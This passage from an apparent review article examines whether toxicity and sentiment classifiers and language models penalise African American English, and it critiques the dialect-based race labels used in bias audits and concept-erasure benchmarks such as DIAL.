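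Suppose that 3% of Black users' tweets contain a certain swear word, and that tweets with the word are twice as likely as others to pass the AAE cut-off. The word will then appear in about 6% of the selected tweets. A filter that flags every tweet with the word will flag about 6% of the selected tweets because of it, compared with 3% of Black users' tweets in general. The dialect gap is real for the sample, but the sample overstates how often the filter flags Black users' tweets.

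Self-reported race removes this circularity, because participants' answers don't depend on the words in their tweets. The race gap of about 1.5 in the 2019 comparison is therefore the better evidence of a disparity between groups. But it doesn't show that the additional labels were mistakes, because nobody had checked which of those tweets were offensive. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and noted that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms around profanity.

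The team also compared the classifiers with human labels on held-out tweets from the training datasets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier labelled 46.3% of the AAE tweets "offensive", compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. For "abusive" in the Founta dataset, the false-positive rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. These gaps are much larger than those in the other comparisons, but the circularity remains because the team again grouped the tweets by AAE score. The dataset's makers may have added to this circularity by searching for terms from a hate-speech list, some of which are common in AAE. Even the harmless AAE tweets in the dataset were therefore likely to contain words that the classifier had learned to associate with offensive language.

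The human labels are also uncertain. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. They showed one group each tweet's dialect, as estimated by the AAE score, and told them to treat it as a proxy for the author's race. They prompted another group to consider the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the same score. Workers said AAE tweets could offend someone 42.5% of the time without a prompt, 33.1% with the dialect prompt, and 30.1% with the race prompt. They said the tweets offended them personally 26.9% of the time without a prompt and 18.0% with the race prompt; the dialect prompt made no significant difference.

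The experiment shows that annotators' judgements depend on who they think is speaking. It doesn't establish which ratings were right, since some annotators may have softened theirs to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of the annotators were white. It also didn't test the effect of knowing an author's actual race, because both prompts relied on the dialect score.

### Swear words and grammar

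If toxicity classifiers penalise AAE, they may be reacting to its grammar, its vocabulary or both. Harris, Halevy and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022). They trained two classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, on the Davidson and Founta datasets, and ran them on 50,000 tweets with AAE scores of at least 0.9. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of the tweets with milder words, such as "butt" for "ass".

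The share of tweets that the Davidson classifier called offensive fell from 96.2% to 64.1%, and the share that the Founta classifier called abusive or hateful fell from 95.7% to 56.5%. Individual words clearly caused many of the flags. But in a manual check of 50 edited tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning, so leftover profanity may explain some of the remaining flags.

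Grammar seemed to matter much less. The Davidson classifier called 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets offensive, and the rate was between 27.9% and 28.7% for tweets with each of three kinds of AAE grammar, including habitual *be* and *ain't*. A fourth category, which included double negatives, had only 138 tweets. But Harris and colleagues compared AAE tweets only with other AAE tweets, so they couldn't show how the classifier would treat the same message in mainstream English. Their results suggest only that one more grammatical feature makes little difference to a tweet that already scores above 0.9. Their word lists also included "gonna" and "wanna", which are hardly specific to AAE.

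Even if vocabulary explains most of the penalty, the penalty may still be a bias against AAE. In "I divorced his ass", "his ass" works as a pronoun, and many Black speakers use the N-word without hostility. Sabadin and colleagues point to results from HateCheck, a set of test messages whose writers decided in advance whether each was hateful. Its makers tested four models in 2021, which handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. HateCheck avoids the circularity because it doesn't select messages by AAE score. The results suggest that these models had learned to classify ordinary swearing as harmless, but not the in-group use of slurs, which matters for gay as well as Black users.

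Differences in topic are a less likely explanation for the gaps, given the results of Resende (2024). *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* tested several toxicity and sentiment tools on text from YouTube, Twitter and two collections of spoken interviews. Heavy use of AAE expressions could make a speaker seem substantially more toxic than speakers who did not use AAE, even when they were talking about nearly the same subject. The results don't show how much the tools were reacting to profanity among those expressions.

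### Newer designs

The Los Angeles emotion study by Dorn and colleagues addressed the lack of reliable labels by having three African-American AAE speakers supply the reference labels for tweets with high dialect density. Four of the emotion-detection models still wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in high-density tweets as in low-density ones. GPT-4o mini also missed joy four times as often. The choice of annotators probably doesn't explain the anger gap, because AAE speakers reported more anger than the other annotators did, which should have reduced false positives on high-density tweets.

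The study only partly removes the circularity, because its density score counts some profanity as AAE. It also grouped tweets by neighbourhood and found that the models predicted more anger in areas with more Black residents, with a typical correlation of 0.27. This comparison is less circular because census data don't depend on a tweet's words, but it can't show who wrote the tweets or whether the writers were angry.

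Researchers can avoid the problem more completely by writing the same message in two varieties. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (March 2026), Törnberg tested 19 language models this way. He rewrote 35 short texts using nine AAE features, including habitual *be*, missing forms of "to be" and double negatives. In a separate experiment, he kept the text the same and changed only a person's name. The table shows the average change in how often the models answered yes, in percentage points.

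| Judgement | Black name instead of white name | AAE instead of mainstream English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Toxic | Not tested | +9.1 |

The choice of proxy reverses the conclusion about hireability. An audit based on names would find a small advantage for Black applicants, while one based on dialect would find a large disadvantage for people who write AAE. All 19 models showed both patterns, although the advantage for Black names was not statistically significant in any single model. Törnberg suggests that developers may have trained models to correct for names, which are easy to audit, but not for dialect. Neither experiment used the self-reported race of real people. The experiment with names measured how models respond to a signal of race, and the one with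 rewritten texts measured how they respond to AAE.

Törnberg chose the features from linguistic research without using AAE scores, so the toxicity result avoids the circularity. Eighteen of the 19 models rated the AAE versions as more toxic, which suggests that grammar and pronunciation spellings can raise toxicity ratings without any added swearing. Harris and colleagues found a different result for grammar, but their classifiers were older and their comparison did not include matched mainstream texts. Törnberg's toxicity test used only 20 pairs of messages, all expressing confrontation or frustration, so the gap may differ for friendlier posts. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer the newest.

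Constructed text may also not resemble what AAE speakers write. Rios (2020), in *FuzzE*, estimated bias by automatically rewriting mainstream English as AAE, and the estimates correlated only moderately with results on real AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that synthetic AAE understates the effects of real dialect. If that holds for Törnberg's texts, the true toxicity penalty may be larger than 9 points.

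Sentence pairs have more natural AAE when they are made by rewriting real AAE tweets in mainstream English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, May 2026) used 2,019 such pairs from an earlier study, in which crowdworkers had written mainstream versions with the same meaning. Three language models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including rudeness and aggression but not toxicity. When they rated tweets one at a time, the models gave AAE versions worse scores on nearly every trait. The average difference in how articulate they rated the tweets was about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Most gaps grew when the models saw both versions together, and in DeepSeek-V3 the average effect increased by about half.

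Each AAE tweet is compared with a crowdworker's rewrite of it, so differences in topic can't explain the gaps. But the AAE tweets in these pairs had been selected with TwitterAAE, at a threshold of 99.9%. Kondapally and colleagues describe this as confidence of "AAVE authorship", although the score estimates the share of AAE-aligned words in a tweet, not who wrote it. Such a high threshold probably favours tweets with the most distinctive vocabulary, including slurs and swear words. If the crowdworkers softened those words, the pairs differ in profanity as well as dialect, and some of the circularity remains. Repeating the test with only the pairs that have the same swear words on both sides would show how much of it remains.

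None of these newer designs measures the gap between groups of real users. Harris and colleagues call for a dataset of posts by Black people who use AAE, with reliable labels for hate speech. If it also included posts by white users and by Black users who write mostly mainstream English, researchers could measure the dialect penalty and the racial disparity on the same posts, and check which posts were wrongly flagged.

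## What has been removed when a model's "race" information is erased?

A toxicity filter can penalise AAE only if its internal processing distinguishes AAE from other text. Language classifiers typically turn each text into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises it, and base their decisions on that list. Concept erasure changes the representation so that other classifiers can no longer predict a chosen attribute, such as race, from it. To check this, researchers train a new classifier to predict the attribute from the altered representations, and they call any above-chance accuracy "leakage".

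Much of this research tests the erasure of "race" on TwitterAAE data, which erasure papers call DIAL. DIAL's labels come from the tweets' words and their authors' neighbourhoods, so a method can succeed on this test without removing information about anyone's race from the model.

### The 2018 experiment

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small neural network on 166,000 tweets to predict whether a tweet had originally contained a happy or sad emoji. They kept only tweets with a TwitterAAE score above 80% and used the AAE and white-aligned labels as proxies for non-Hispanic Black and white authors. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time and knowing the dialect would not help predict the emoji.

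The network still encoded the dialect label. A new classifier that saw only the network's representations recovered the label for 64.5% of tweets. Elazar and Goldberg then tried to remove it with adversarial training, in which an extra classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the label while the network learns to make it fail. If $h(x)$ is the representation of tweet $x$, $y$ the sentiment and $z$ the dialect label, the two sides minimise

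$$\text{adversary: } L(\text{adv}(h(x)), z) \qquad \text{network: } L(c(h(x)), y) - L(\text{adv}(h(x)), z)$$

where $c$ is the sentiment classifier and $L$ measures prediction error. The minus sign rewards the network when the adversary gets the label wrong.

After 50 passes over the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a fresh classifier, the attacker, on its representations. With the same design and tweets as the adversary, the attacker reached 56.0% accuracy. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The attacker probably did better because the network only had to defeat the adversary as it was at each moment, while the attacker trained on a network that had stopped changing. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but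 no variant removed the label completely.

### What the attacker recovered

Elazar and Goldberg warn that their race labels are an "extreme case", because the labeling method relies heavily on the language of the tweets. A classifier that recovers such a label from a representation is partly reconstructing the TwitterAAE score from traces of the words that produced it. Its success shows that the network encodes dialect and other features that correlate with the score, but not that the network contains information about the author's race beyond what those features provide.

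Among the tweets that at least nine of ten attackers labelled correctly, those with the AAE label included "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house", which have recognisable AAE features, but also "Getting ready for school", which has none. Those with the white-aligned label included "I want to be tan again" and "Been doing Spanish homework for 2 hours". The attackers therefore probably relied partly on subject matter.

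Elazar and Goldberg also tested gender and age, using tweets by 436 people whose labels came from outside the tweets. Annotators judged gender from names and photographs, and worked out age from published birth dates or the years people started their degrees. The last two columns of the table are for networks trained to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user.

| Attribute | Classifier trained directly on the label | Recovered from the network | Recovered after adversarial training |
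|---|---|---|---|
| "Race" (TwitterAAE) | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

"Race" looks much easier to detect than gender or age, as one would expect of a label built from language, but the comparison is only suggestive. The gender and age tweets came from a different and much smaller group of users. The 80% cut-off also selects tweets whose language is typical of a dialect. The gender and age tweets were not selected this way, although annotators left out people whose gender was unclear. Race may also really be easier to detect from language than gender is.

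The size of the effect depends on how often the dialect label matches the author's race, which nobody has measured for these tweets. If it matched for three tweets in four, and its errors were unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier would identify the author's race correctly in

$$0.75 \times 83.9\% + 0.25 \times 16.1\% \approx 67\%$$

of cases, about the same as for gender. The attacker's 56.0% in the sentiment experiment would shrink to 53%.

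The study's main conclusion is that researchers should not treat an adversary's failure during training as proof that an attribute is gone. This conclusion doesn't depend on the race labels, because the attacker also predicted gender and age more accurately than the adversary did.

### How dialect became "black individuals"

Later papers used the 2018 set-up as a benchmark, often without repeating its warning. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, put "race" in quotation marks and call the two groups speakers of AAE and SAE, but their results table's caption refers to "tweets written by black individuals". Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, repeat that phrase and describe the labels as "users' ethnic affiliations". They explain that neighbourhood demographics serve as a proxy, but don't mention that the labels also depend on the words in the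 tweets.

Both papers use a deliberately skewed version of the sentiment task. At a ratio of 0.8, 80% of the happy tweets are in AAE and 80% of the sad ones are in white-aligned English. A classifier can then do well by treating AAE as a sign of happiness, but it will tend to miss happy tweets in white-aligned English. The researchers measure this with the true-positive-rate gap, the difference between the two groups in how often the classifier recognises the same sentiment. If it recognised 90% of happy AAE tweets and 45% of happy white-aligned ones, the gap would be 0.45.

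The 2020 method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the dialect label from the representations. The classifier's weights $w$ define a direction, and the method removes the part of each representation $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

It then trains another classifier on what is left and repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than guessing. At a ratio of 0.8, this reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but sentiment accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With balanced data, the gap fell only from 0.19 to 0.16.

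Removing everything that a linear classifier can use may leave a lot of information that other classifiers can use. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word representations, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

Spectral removal, the 2022 method, finds the directions in the representations that vary most closely with the label and removes them in one step. In Shao and colleagues' own comparison at a ratio of 0.8, it reduced the gap from 0.40 to 0.18 and kept accuracy at 72%. Nullspace projection reduced the gap to 0.01, but accuracy fell to 52%. The gap has to be judged alongside accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random does equally badly for every group and so has no gap.

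The researchers created the link between dialect and happiness themselves. The benchmark is a good test of whether a method can break such a link, but it doesn't measure how strong the link is in ordinary tweets or how much harm a sentiment classifier does. The sentiment labels are also rough. Elazar and Goldberg note that the use of some emojis correlates highly with the demographic labels, so part of the gap may come from differences in what people mean by an emoji.

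### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) acknowledges that the "race" label in DIAL corresponds to a tweet's linguistic style, but reports its results as "race erasure" and concludes that its method reduces racial bias. The method, LEOPARD, looks for a smaller set of dimensions in which the representations of the two groups have the same distribution, so that even a non-linear classifier has little information for telling them apart. Its "cascaded" version removes the linear information first. The paper compares LEOPARD with two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, on balanced data.

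| Method | Dialect label recovered | Sentiment accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 75.8% | 0.150 |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 0.071 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 0.066 |
| LEOPARD, standard | 56.8% | 67.4% | 0.042 |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 57.2% | 70.2% | 0.051 |

FaRM and KRaM removed more of the dialect label and preserved more accuracy than LEOPARD, but LEOPARD left a smaller gap between dialect groups. So even for dialect, removing more of the label does not necessarily make treatment more equal.

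*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) trains one network to compress each representation and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version and the label. Because the second network receives the label separately, the compressed version can leave out the label and keep everything else. A penalty discourages any remaining statistical dependence between the compressed version and the label.

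On DIAL, their method preserved more accuracy at similar leakage than the strongest earlier method when neither used sentiment or mention labels. Compared with a version of the earlier method that used these labels, it did equally well on the mention task and better on sentiment when leakage was low. About 63% of the tweets in their sentiment data are white-aligned, so always guessing that label would be right about 63% of the time. Their leakage figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from balanced versions of the data.

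Simai and colleagues also call the attribute race in their experiments, but in their ethics statement they describe the labels as "dialect-based proxies rather than self-reported attributes" and add that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

### What the benchmark can support

Researchers can use DIAL to compare how well methods remove a particular two-class label, even if the label doesn't measure race, because every method is tested on the same one. But the ranking may not hold for other attributes. LEOPARD did better than FaRM and KRaM at removing gender from short biographies while preserving information about profession, but worse on DIAL. The ranking could also differ in a test with self-reported race.

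The benchmark can't show that a method has removed race. Suppose that $Z$ is the erased representation, $C$ the dialect label and $R$ the author's race, and that $I$ measures how much information one variable carries about another. Erasing the label would also erase race if

$$I(Z;R) \le I(Z;C)$$

which is guaranteed when the representation carries no information about race beyond what the label provides. Real tweets can easily break that condition. "As a Black woman, I disagree" states its author's race in mainstream English. If TwitterAAE scored the sentence as white-aligned, an eraser trained on that label would have no reason to remove the statement. The binary label also ignores how strongly a tweet is marked as AAE, which may carry information about its author too.

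For the same reason, equal error rates for AAE and white-aligned tweets don't establish equal error rates for Black and white users. Elazar and Goldberg prove that, with their balanced data, complete erasure would guarantee several standard forms of fairness, but only between the groups that the labels define. To test for racial fairness, researchers would need to compare the classifier's errors before and after erasure on texts by people who had reported their race.

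Even with perfect race labels, erasure would sometimes have to destroy useful information. Simai and colleagues assume in their theory that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. In a simulation, they made one useful feature increasingly dependent on the attribute. Their method kept leakage at chance but removed more and more of that feature, while unrelated features remained almost intact. If AAE and white-aligned tweets differ in subject matter, completely erasing dialect must also remove some information about the subject.

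### Removing dialect from a toxicity filter

Dialect is a more suitable target when the problem is a filter that reacts to AAE. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training to make toxicity classifiers less sensitive to AAE. They labelled tweets that passed the 80% cut-off as AAE and all others as non-AAE.

On the Founta dataset, the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier labeled abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. On the Davidson dataset, the share labeled offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones on which the method could improve.

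Longer training removed more dialect information, but the accuracy of hate-speech detection "drops drastically" after six passes over the Davidson data and eight over the Founta data. Xia and colleagues conclude that they could not eliminate dialect information without making the classifier worse at its task. Some of that loss may be misleading, because they measured accuracy against annotations that probably overstate the toxicity of AAE, and a fairer classifier would disagree with those annotations more often. But the network could also have lost information it needed to detect real abuse. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test set with more reliable labels.

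The study also used the adversary's own accuracy to track how much dialect information was removed, a measure Elazar and Goldberg had found unreliable. A newly trained attacker might have recovered more. The lower false-positive rates on the Founta data are better evidence of improvement because they measure how the classifier labels AAE tweets.

Another response is to train without demographic labels. In *BLIND* (2022), Orgad and Belinkov train a second model to predict when the main classifier will be right. If the classifier's success on an example is easy to predict, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut, such as an association between a dialect and a sentiment, so the method gives that example less weight.

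BLIND avoids assigning a race or dialect to anyone during training, which answers part of the objection to demographic inference. But some examples, such as a tweet that says "I love this", can be easy to classify for a good reason, and the method doesn't distinguish them from examples that are easy because of a biased shortcut. Researchers also still need group labels to check whether a disparity has shrunk. For racial bias, Orgad and Belinkov used TwitterAAE's dialect labels, so their evaluation still relied on dialect as a proxy for race.

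### When losing dialect is the harm

A chatbot that continues or edits its users' writing may need to reproduce their dialect, while a sentiment classifier does not. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, from July 2026, treats the replacement of AAE with mainstream English as a harm. It tested six language models on 17,479 AAE tweets, each paired with a machine translation into mainstream English. Even after text in AAE, every model assigned a higher probability to the mainstream continuation, which may partly reflect the more uniform spelling of mainstream English. When the models had to choose between the two continuations, four chose the mainstream one more often, one showed no clear preference and one, Gemma-3, chose AAE 63.4% of the time.

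The researchers' proposed remedy adds a dialect direction to a model's representations as it runs, whereas nullspace projection would remove such a direction. They computed the direction by averaging the difference between each model's representations of AAE and mainstream versions of the same text. Adding it made the models 18 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose an AAE continuation after AAE text, and barely changed their choices after mainstream text.

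It also made the models' sentiment judgements less dependent on dialect. Phi-4 gave both versions of a tweet the same label 86% of the time, up from 74%. A model can therefore treat two dialects more equally without losing the ability to distinguish them, though the study tested no models larger than 70 billion parameters.

In the study of social harms, "erasure" has a different meaning. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, including Su Lin Blodgett, 2026) defines it as giving something, such as a language variety, less emphasis than it would have in a better alternative. An alternative is better if it does less to reproduce unjust social or historical patterns.

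Under this definition, a chatbot that rewrites a user's AAE could cause erasure. The better alternative would be a reply that keeps the user's dialect, and the unjust pattern would be the long history of schools and employers penalising AAE. The definition lets the judgement depend on context, which matters because Sandoval and colleagues found that the Black Americans they surveyed often preferred mainstream English from a chatbot in formal settings.

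Liu and colleagues look for harm in what a system produces, and their review excludes the technical removal of information from a model's weights. Removing dialect from a sentiment classifier's representations would not count as a harm merely because researchers call it erasure. If the same technique left a writing assistant unable to continue a message in AAE, their definition of erasure could apply to the assistant's text.
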